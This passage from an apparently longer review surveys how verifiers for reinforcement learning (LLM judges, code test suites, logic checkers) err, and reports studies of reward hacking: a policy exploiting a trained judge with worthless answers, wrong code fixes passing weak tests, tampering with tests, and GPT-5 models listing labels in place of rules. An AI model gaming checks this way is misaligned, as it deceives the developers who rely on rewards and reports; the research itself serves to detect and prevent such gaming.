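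Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off with Math-Verify and a small DeepSeek model not trained as a judge. On DeepScaleR, the second opinion raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8%, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong also rose, from 0.5% to 1.4%. On the harder Skywork-OR1, recall rose less, from 87.7% to 90.3%, and the wrong share rose more, from 1.2% to 4.6%, so a second opinion from the same judge can be more useful on some datasets than on others.

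Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, to review Prime Verifier's rejections. It added about 6% to training time. With TinyV, the average score over four benchmarks after training was 54.5% instead of 51.8% for one model and 60.0% instead of 57.2% for another. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

Most of the first model's gain came from a 10-point rise on a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions with hard-to-check answers. Its average gain on the other three benchmarks was 0.2 points. The second model gained 1.6 points on those three, mostly from four extra correct answers on an 83-question test. Prime Verifier graded these three benchmarks, so any correct answer in a form it rejects was marked wrong.

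### Why better checking often helps only slightly

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to how well it works in training. Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy four times on DeepScaleR, using Math-Verify either alone or with a second opinion. The middle columns describe the judge's performance on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, and the last gives the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks:

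| Second opinion | Precision | Recall | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, no training as a judge | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| The same model, trained as a judge | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 57.0 |

Training the DeepSeek judge improved its precision and recall but made the policy worse. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses did not. The policy had found worthless answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy later collapsed. In direct tests, the untrained judge was also vulnerable to such answers, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues think the policy was not strong enough to do so, in which case a stronger one might succeed. They found no such exploitation with an xVerify model as the second opinion, and they recommend judges that give a direct verdict.

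The fourth row of the table needs a different explanation, because the results were about the same even though general-verifier was far more accurate than the untrained judge. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that xVerify is a much more accurate classifier than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

The checkers agree on most responses. Math-Verify accepts about 94% of correct answers on DeepScaleR, so even a perfect judge would change the reward for only a small minority of responses. Many of those changes matter little because the policy still learns from other correct responses to the same problem that passed. The policy can also adapt to the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to add the box that Math-Verify looks for. After that, a more flexible judge has fewer errors to correct.

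Large differences in accuracy between judges still matter. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of training experiments with the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Adding a second checker can also help more where rule-based checkers do badly. On general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers. When Huang and colleagues added general-verifier as a second checker there, the trained policy scored 45.0% instead of 41.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The test has only 198 questions, so the difference is about seven answers.

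## What does passing a set of tests show about a program?

A test suite compares a program's outputs on prepared inputs with those of a reference program. It compares outputs rather than text because two correct programs can look completely different. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, although some designers reward the fraction of tests passed.

Gupta and Joshi find that test suites, unlike rule-based answer checkers, tend to err by accepting wrong programs. Tests taken from large software projects also often reject correct programs.

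### A wrong program that passes

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the common elements but then converted the result to a set and back to a list, which can undo the sorting because Python sets do not keep their elements in order.

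| Input lists | Correct output | Program's output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] | Original |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | Original |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | Original |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] | Added later |

The standard version of Python arranges whole numbers in a small set by their remainder when divided by 8. So 2, 3 and 4 stay in order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out before 1. Each of the three original inputs contains an 8, but in only one of its two lists, so these tests don't reveal the error.

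Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests automatically. It gives ChatGPT a reference program and asks for inputs that might expose errors. It then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item, and discards any inputs that break the problem's rules. Finally, it runs the reference and candidate programs on the remaining inputs and compares their outputs. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 language models, the largest drop in measured pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on *k*. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on the expanded ones.

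The choice of inputs matters more than their number. A reduced set averaging 16 tests per problem was almost as effective as the full one. But the expected outputs come from a reference program, so errors in that program can make them wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that about 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are faulty.

### Tests taken from software projects

Coding agents are models that read, run and edit code over many steps. Many of their training tasks come from the public history of real projects. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes starting with a reported problem, called an issue, and the change that resolved it. The team separates the tests in that change from the fix, restores the older code, and confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. The agent sees the issue but not the tests. This procedure shows that a correct fix can earn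 the reward, but not that wrong fixes will fail or that other correct fixes will pass.

Rajan (June 2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested whether wrong fixes could pass a project's own tests. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote fixes meant to pass the tests while getting the behavior wrong. It had up to three rounds of attempts on tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and could learn from earlier failures. Its fixes passed on 9 of 49 tasks (18.4%) in the first round and on 14 (28.5%) across all rounds. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, it had one attempt per task and passed on 4 of 16 (25%). The audit counted any fix that passed the tests as a success, so the totals could include fixes that were right by accident.

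These rates depend on how hard someone looks for a wrong fix, and they don't measure how often a model in training would write one. The 49 tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. But a much larger audit in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had similar results. A plausible wrong fix written from the issue alone earned full reward on 5,351 of 17,861 training tasks, or 30%.

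Rajan also compared 134 models' published results on the 14 flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks with their results on the other 35. Among tasks that software developers rated as equally difficult, the models' pass rate was 14 percentage points higher on the flagged ones. This could mean that models often submit wrong fixes that pass, but the flagged tasks might also be easier in ways the ratings don't reflect. The 95% interval of 12 to 16 points looks too narrow, because it treats the models as independent although they all attempted the same few tasks.

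### An experiment with weak tests as the reward

Rajan's suggested next step was to train the same model on weak and on repaired tests. Chuyifei Zhang (2026) did this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three original tests, and EvalPlus adds about 105 more.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model with GRPO on 250 problems. Five runs were rewarded by the original tests and five by the extra tests alone, with everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main question and the criterion for answering it before seeing the results.

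In the runs rewarded by the original tests, about 58.8% of responses passed and earned reward during training, compared with 50.4% in the other runs, a difference of 8.37 percentage points. Nearly all of this difference came from programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, which made up 8.8% of responses.

On 292 problems held out from training, the runs rewarded with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, even though those tests were also used for grading, which should have favored these runs. The 90% interval ran from −0.42 to +0.74, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

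Still, 1.5 points is a generous limit for this experiment, because training raised held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. Even a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of a typical gain. Zhang's result rules out a large loss of accuracy from weak tests, but a smaller loss remains possible.

### Why the harm was small

Zhang classified all 2,821 apparent false positives that earned reward during training and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong programs. Many others were not wrong but failed because of unreasonable time limits, invalid inputs or faulty extra tests. For example, one problem asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters, and a bug in its reference program gave 48 of the 102 extra tests wrong expected answers. For "Aaa", the expected answer was 0 instead of 1. The confirmed share fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as Zhang found more such faults, so 15.30% is not an estimate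 of how many accepted programs were wrong.

The original tests still favored correct programs overall. Suppose three correct programs and one wrong one pass, and four others fail. All four passing programs get an advantage of +1, so three quarters of the positive advantage goes to correct programs, and the update makes the four failures less likely. The update does serious harm mainly when every passing program is wrong. Judged by the extra tests, this happened in only 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass.

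The policy also had no general trick to learn. On the problem that most persistently produced false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and false positives stayed at about 15% of rewarded responses throughout training. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests.

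However, it had little opportunity to learn this. Based on the published counts, each run had about 6,400 responses, so each problem came up only about three times. Zhang later trained two other small models for twice as long and again found no increase in false positives. For one of them, the test would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time.

### Larger models and longer tasks

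*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter agent on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real projects. Of 1,854 distinct fixes that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong. This count is conservative because it includes only fixes that two language models judged wrong and that demonstrably broke something that had worked before. In another 37.3% of cases, the two models did not both judge the fix correct.

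The team then added tests to 143 of 512 training tasks, and the new tests caught about a quarter of the false positives. The reward on those tasks fell by 13 points, but scores on two held-out benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The reward fell by about as much when the team applied the new tests to fixes from the agent trained without them, so the agent trained with them had hardly adapted to them.

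This agrees with the MBPP experiment, except that the held-out benchmarks here have weak tests of their own, so they can't be used to tell whether the agent now writes fewer wrong fixes that pass. *Arctic-SWE* reports the opposite result, that strengthening the tests on 4,889 tasks improved held-out scores, although Zhang and colleagues note that this comparison used single runs. The disagreement might be because *Arctic-SWE* had stronger tests on every task, while Zhang and colleagues had them on about a quarter. I would treat the value of removing false positives for large agents as an open question.

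 The evidence is clearer for the opposite error.

Of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. In one task, the fix must add a warning. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence that the project's developers used. All eight responses in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only because they had not, so the update rewarded a lucky guess about wording. The team removed or repaired most such cases, and training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on unaudited tasks of similar difficulty.

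### Interference with the grading

A wrong program can pass a weak test suite because none of the tests use an input on which it fails. A policy can also pass by cheating, for instance by altering the tests or finding the official solution. More tests do little to prevent this, so developers have to isolate the grading from the program and monitor how the policy reached its result.

The Qwen Team combined such monitoring with a filter for badly specified tasks. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved illegitimately fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A targeted search of the MBPP experiment's false positives found no sign of this kind of failure, so the experiment provides little evidence about it. Such failures may also be more serious, since Rajan notes that Anthropic has linked learned cheating on coding tasks to misbehavior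 elsewhere.

### Better tests, and tests of the tests

Hiding the tests stops a policy from returning expected outputs it has seen, but it doesn't catch ordinary bugs that affect only untested inputs, as in the sorting example. Each reward also carries a little information about the hidden tests, so a policy can adapt to them without seeing them.

Generating more tests can catch such mistakes, but the added tests can also reject correct programs. On one difficult problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the false positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, while the share of correct programs accepted fell from 100% to 80.52%.

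Models often write faulty tests, too. When Rajan used a model to repair weak test suites, 65 of 105 new tests (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. One required a function to do the opposite of its job. A model judge had approved repairs for 10 of 11 tasks, but only one of eight sampled tests that it had approved worked as intended. Running every new test on the reference fix and discarding those that failed exposed the faults with little effort. With retries, this procedure repaired the test suites for nine of the 11 tasks. It still can't detect a test that accepts the reference fix but rejects a different correct one.

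Developers can also test the verifier itself before training. Software engineers have long used a similar method, *mutation testing*, in which they plant small bugs in a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤, and count how many the tests catch. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, gave deliberately wrong programs to a weak code checker and a strict one. The weak checker accepted 55.7% of them and the strict one accepted none. Ray built the weak checker with known bugs and the strict one to avoid them, so these figures don't estimate how often real verifiers fail. The main set also contained no correct programs. A useful test needs them as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a checker that rejects everything would do as well as the strict one.

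The policy's own early attempts may be a better source of wrong programs. In the MBPP experiment, the 16 samples per problem predicted which problems would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Just 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the false positives, so developers could inspect a few suites by hand instead of generating thousands of new tests.

### Proof against a specification

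Liu and colleagues, who built EvalPlus, describe formal verification as the ideal, because a proof covers every input. It requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the common-elements problem, three conditions are enough:

1. Each element of the output is larger than the one before it.
2. Every element of the output is in both input lists.
3. Every element that is in both input lists is in the output.

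A program that intersects the two lists as sets and then sorts the result can be proved correct in two steps. The intersection contains exactly the common elements, once each, which satisfies conditions 2 and 3. Sorting puts them in increasing order without adding or removing any, which satisfies condition 1. For ChatGPT's program, the proof fails at the last line because converting a list to a set may not preserve its order, so the error can be found without thinking to test the number 8.

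But the proof shows only that the program meets the stated conditions. Without condition 3, a program that always returns an empty list could be proved correct, and without condition 1, so could ChatGPT's program. Even all three conditions allow a program that takes a year to finish or scrambles the input lists.

Real projects rarely have a specification this precise. In about half of the cases where a SWE-Gym test was judged to reject correct fixes, the test checked for behavior that the issue never requested. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair such tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. The model passed the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, and one task went from no passes to seven after a single sentence was added. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met the team's standards, which required that the new text not reveal the solution and that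 the repaired task pass a new audit.

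## Can a logic task be passed without doing the reasoning?

Unlike most software projects, logic tasks usually have precise specifications, so a logic checker can judge reliably whether a response meets the stated conditions. However, a response can sometimes meet them without the reasoning that the task was meant to exercise. How easily this happens depends on the kind of task:

| Task | Example | What the checker does |
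|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every train with a red car goes east. Train 3 goes west. True or false: train 3 has a red car. | Compares one word with the stored answer |
| Constraint puzzle | Put trains A, B and C in a row so that B is to the left of C and A is neither first nor last. | Tests the proposed order against each condition |
| Induction | Here are ten trains, with their cars and directions. Find a rule for which trains go east. | Applies the proposed rule to the ten trains |

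### Guessing

A policy that answers true-or-false questions at random passes half the time. Suppose it works out the answer in two of eight responses and guesses in the other six. On average, three of the guesses will be right, so five responses pass, and three of those five are guesses. In general, if the policy works out the answer in a share *s* of its responses, the share of passes that it worked out is

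$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/2} = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

which is 40% for *s* = 25%. A pass only doubles the odds that the policy worked out the answer, here from 1:3 to 2:3. With *n* equally likely answers, a pass multiplies the odds by *n*.

Guesses also add noise to training. On a problem with thousands of possible answers, eight guesses would almost certainly all fail, and the group would have no effect on the policy. On a true-or-false question, eight guesses all pass or all fail less than 1% of the time, so nearly every group produces an update. The update favors the guesses that passed, although they passed by chance and not because of their reasoning. It may teach the policy the right answer to that question, but not how to derive it.

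Guessing succeeds less often when a task has more possible answers. Adding "unknown" as a third answer cuts the guesser's pass rate to one in three. The train puzzle in the table has six possible orders, and only one is correct. A puzzle about five houses that differ in five features has 120⁵, or about 25 billion, possible arrangements. Turning such a puzzle into a multiple-choice question makes guessing easy again, as in the 500 puzzles that *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used to test a trained model. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) used 40 tasks from the REASONING GYM library in its experiments, favoring those with more than two possible answers.

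A model can also solve a constraint puzzle by leaving the search to other software. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes deliberately training a model to do this. The model first imitates 1,260 example responses, each containing a working program for a solver. The resulting solutions are just as correct, but they are not evidence that the model could do the search itself.

Training a copy of a model on random rewards can show how much the model learns from the labels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *VeriLogic* with an 8-billion-parameter model on deduction questions whose answers are true, false or unknown. The model scored 90.0% before training, 92.7% after training on rewards for the right label and format, and 91.9% after training on random rewards. The last two scores differ by about 13 of 1,700 test questions, which could be chance. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend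 on the rewards being related to the answers. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, however, random rewards made little difference.

### A rule or a list

Guessing a rule is hard, but an induction task can have a different loophole. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, illustrate it with train0, which has a red car and goes east, and train1, which has a blue car and goes west. The task is to find a minimal rule that captures the pattern in the trains' features, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model can answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". A checker that tests only the directions of the given trains accepts both answers, even though the second doesn't predict the direction of any other train.

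To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues keep the model's output and change the task. A program gives every train and car a new name, while the colors, the other features and the directions stay the same. So train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The checker then applies the same output to the renamed trains:

| Output | Original trains | Renamed trains |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Right for both | Right for both |
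| train0 goes east, train1 goes west | Right for both | Fails, because neither name exists any more |

An output that passes the original check but fails the renamed one is a *shortcut*. The test doesn't need the model's reasoning trace, so it works on commercial models whose traces are hidden.

Some shortcuts look like rules. One of GPT-5's answers amounts to "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or the next car on this list, and so on up to car10_1". This identifies individual trains by the names of their cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have pressured the model to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model had to give a rule, and this answer has the form of one. The renaming test detects the shortcut under either explanation.

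### Which models took the shortcut?

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, divided equally into four tiers of difficulty. The table shows the results for selected models:

| Model | Hard tasks passed after renaming | Shortcuts: basic and easy (of 500) | Shortcuts: medium (of 250) | Shortcuts: hard (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 23 | 59 |
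| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original check, which tests only the given labels, can be misleading. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, took a shortcut on 74% of the hard tasks and found a real rule for 3%, so this check would have scored it at about 77%. GPT-5 would have scored about 50% and looked like the weaker model.

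Over 90% of all shortcuts occurred on the harder half of the tasks, although these tasks did have rules to find. *ReaComp* (2026) reports that conventional search programs kept finding rules on the same benchmark's hardest levels, while the accuracy of language models collapsed.

Shortcuts also became more common as reasoning effort increased. For GPT-5 mini, Helff and colleagues report 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (though the counts by tier add up to 83). They suggest that the model may use some of the extra computation to find shortcuts. But it also found many more real rules. Between low and high effort, the number of hard tasks it passed after renaming rose by about 90, while shortcuts on those tasks rose by 59.

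Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. They found none in the GPT-4 family, the chat version of GPT-5 or three Ministral models, all of which they classify as trained without it. This comparison is limited because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because between 39% and 53% of the Ministral models' answers had invalid syntax, which left fewer chances for a shortcut to pass. Two of the three Olmo models, which are open models trained with RLVR, also took no shortcuts. The third, Olmo 3.1, did take them, and it had more of the same kind of training as Olmo 3 32B.

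A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its reward from the original check and the other from the renamed check, with everything else the same. They scored both copies on both checks, out of a maximum of 10. For the copy trained on the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the renamed check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. For the copy trained on the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

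So rewarding correct labels can teach a model to list them, and renaming the objects removes the incentive. The experiment used one benchmark and one small model, with one run per checker, and it doesn't establish how GPT-5 mini came to list labels. The models in the wider comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts may not hold for current models.

### Rules that fit only the given examples

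Renaming the trains and cars doesn't catch every answer that fails to generalise. A model could give the rule "a train goes east if it has a long red car, or a short blue car and a green one, or exactly three yellow cars", with one condition for each eastbound train in the task. The rule doesn't mention any train or car by name, so it still passes after they are renamed, but it may be wrong about a train outside the task.

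In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) found this problem in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each task shows several small collections of objects, with their properties and relations, and marks some of the objects. The model has to write one logical formula that picks out the marked objects in every collection. The formula can't contain names, so the model can't list the objects.

Batzoglou then tested the accepted formulas on new collections, labeled using the original formula that had generated the task. GPT-5.4's formulas that were at most one symbol longer than the original classified every object correctly in 92.6% of the new collections, compared with 24.8% for its longer formulas. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 86.8% and 20.6%. Harder tasks might lead to longer formulas, so Batzoglou also compared different models' formulas for the same task. The compact ones matched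 86.9% of new collections and the bloated ones 12.5%.

The long formulas fit everything in the task, so they aren't logically wrong. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and a designer who wants the intended one has to test formulas on new examples, or at least favor short formulas. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) uses 300 of the same tasks but counts a task as solved when the formula matches every given label, so its scores can include rules that wouldn't generalize.

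Acting correctly on a rule is also imperfect evidence that a model has found it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests rule induction with text games, which a model can sometimes win by looking up similar examples from earlier in the game. Models that could state the rule tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was only 0.54, compared with 0.85 for humans.

### Asking for the derivation

In deduction tasks, a designer can make guessing nearly useless by requiring a derivation that a program can check, because a lucky answer then fails unless a valid argument comes with it. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), which is about proving that two programs behave alike, sets out the requirements for such a proof. The checker must be able to read it, each step must follow from a rule or a valid assumption, every premise it needs must be justified, and it must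 concern the given problem.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, measured how much easier it is to give a verdict than to justify one. They used proof languages simple enough to explain in a short prompt. In one task, models judged 300 proofs, half of them wrong, and had to identify the first error in each wrong proof. A harder set contained 53 wrong proofs among 300. The last two columns cover only those 53:

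| Model | Right verdict, first set | Right verdict and error, first set | Right verdict, 53 wrong proofs | Right verdict and error, 53 wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 94% | 2% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% | 91% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 100% | 88% |

GPT-4o's 94% is weak evidence of reasoning, because it also rejected nearly all the correct proofs. The stronger models could usually justify their verdicts on the first set, but for about a quarter of the 53 wrong proofs, GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict without locating the error. Not every such gap is due to guessing. In the first set, for example, a model got no credit if it found a real error later in the proof or misclassified the first error.

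A model can also score well by guessing when a test has unequal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs. In a set of 50 proofs with more than 700 lines each, 41 were correct, so answering "correct" every time would score 82%, compared with 69% for the best of four leading models.

The models showed a different weakness when they had to write proofs. In another set of 300 problems, every conclusion followed from its premises, so a model asked only whether it followed could have scored 100% by always answering yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid proofs for 72% of them, GPT-5.2 for 53% and Claude Opus 4.5 for 44%. Some mistakes were elementary. GPT-5.2 once concluded that A15 was true from "A16 or A15". When asked about this step on its own, it rejected the inference and gave a counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false.

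Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked nine strong models whether 928 invalid steps from the models' own proofs were valid, and the models rejected all of them. Since every step was invalid, a model that always answered no would have done equally well, but the models also supplied counterexamples. They could evidently apply the rules of inference to single steps but failed to apply them consistently in a long proof, a failure that questions about single inferences would have missed.

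When a task requires a formal derivation, sound reasoning can fail the check. On an easier set of problems, a strict checker accepted 62% of GPT-5's proofs, while one that overlooked minor notation slips accepted 92%. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), only 202 of 386 complete derivations written by people (52.3%) passed an automatic check. The other 184 were not necessarily illogical, because some of the failures may reflect errors in translating the steps into formal logic or missing references to earlier steps.

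Derivations can also supply part of the reward. In the *VeriLogic* experiments, Chen and colleagues had the model argue separately that a claim was true, that it was false and that it was unknown. The first two arguments included proofs in Lean, and each argument earned its own reward. This raised accuracy from 92.7% with the label reward to 93.7%, again a small difference. Letting the trained model repair rejected proofs up to three times during the test raised accuracy to 96.5%.

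The "unknown" argument had no proof to check, so a policy could still guess the answer. But an answer of "unknown" can have a certificate too. Suppose every train with a red car goes east, and train 3 goes east. To show that these facts don't determine whether train 3 has a red car, the policy only has to describe two situations that fit them, one in which train 3 has a red car and one in which all its cars are blue.

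## What happens when a model is trained against a verifier that makes mistakes?

A verifier's mistakes can slow training, stop it early or leave the policy worse than it was at the start. The outcome depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn than on how often they occur.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, purely by chance. A correct response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so the difference between them is 0.7 instead of 1. With a false positive rate ρ⁺ and a false negative rate ρ⁻, the difference is

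$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. To see its effect on training, let *s* be the share of responses to a problem that are correct. The average reward is

$$s(1-\rho^-) + (1-s)\rho^+ = \rho^+ + Js$$

Subtracting this average leaves a correct response with an expected advantage of *J*(1 − *s*) and a wrong one with −*Js*. A perfect verifier would give 1 − *s* and −*s*. Random errors therefore multiply both expected advantages by *J*, which is 0.7 here, and the reward that wrong answers get by luck cancels out.

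GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. In a large group, the signal for a problem that the policy solves 25% of the time falls to 68% of its error-free size, and little of that drop comes from the change in standard deviation. For a problem solved 1% of the time, the signal falls to 23%, because the errors triple the standard deviation. Random errors therefore remove most of the large push that GRPO normally gives rare successes.

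Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this leads over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the policy only drifts. If it is below zero, wrong answers take over. The model also implies that a policy that never solves a problem (*p* = 1) can't start learning it.

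Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive *J* as "rate, not fate", meaning that verifier errors delay training but do not change where it ends. They estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. However, their equations imply a much longer delay late in training. The model's remaining error rate, *p*, eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² if the verifier makes no false negatives, but only 1/*t* if it makes any. With false negatives, cutting *p* to a hundredth of its value therefore takes 100 times as many steps, rather than 10 times as many.

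They tested the prediction by flipping the verdicts of a test suite at random while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs:

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
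| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the model predicts. The collapse in the last row is steep for a *J* so close to zero. To explain this, Rad and colleagues suggest that if the failing policy writes longer responses, more of them hit the length limit and get no reward even when they are on the way to a correct answer, which lowers *J* further.

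The two rows with *J* = 0.3 show that *J* alone doesn't determine the speed. False positives did more damage here because of the standard deviation, σ. For a problem solved 12.8% of the time, *J*/σ is 1.56 when the verifier only makes false negatives and 0.68 when it only makes false positives. For a problem that the policy nearly always solves, *J*/σ is lower with false negatives, so they become the more harmful error as the policy improves.

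### Does random noise change the final result?

Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps, so their experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power would let noisy runs catch up, using two small Qwen models on school word problems. The extra computing power went to generating more responses per problem, and the accuracy gap persisted even with much more of it.

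A penalty for drifting away from the original model can also make the loss in accuracy permanent, because training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and verifier errors weaken the reward's effect. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the final accuracy is then strictly lower. How much lower depends on the strength of the penalty. For a model that starts at 20% accuracy and a verifier with the error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 from above, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 84% with a penalty coefficient of 0.5, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect verifier. With a coefficient of 0.1, it gives more than 99.9%.

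Gupta and Joshi report that random verifier errors lowered scores by anywhere from 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments. These runs had a fixed length and left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of an update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the errors probably did not cause the whole drop.

The grouping of errors matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and sometimes reversed the verdicts on a whole group of responses. This flips the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*. Both error rates equal *p*, so *J* = 1 − 2*p*, and the average is again *J* times the correct advantage.

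Without errors, the trained model's average score was 89.0%. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, reversing 30% lowered it by about two, and reversing 40% caused a substantial drop. These results are less reassuring than the paper's title because the validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points. Plesner and colleagues state that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

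Flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual responses did more harm than flipping all the verdicts in 10% of groups. The best scores were 86.4% and 89.1% respectively, though the first comes from only two runs. A likely reason is that individual flips can reward wrong responses to problems the policy can't yet solve. If all eight responses to a problem fail and the verifier flips their verdicts together, all eight pass and the advantages remain zero. If it flips each verdict with a 10% chance, at least one wrong response passes 57% of the time, and the update rewards it.

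### Planting errors that the policy can learn

Real verifiers' errors are usually systematic, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. The verifier's error rates then change during training.

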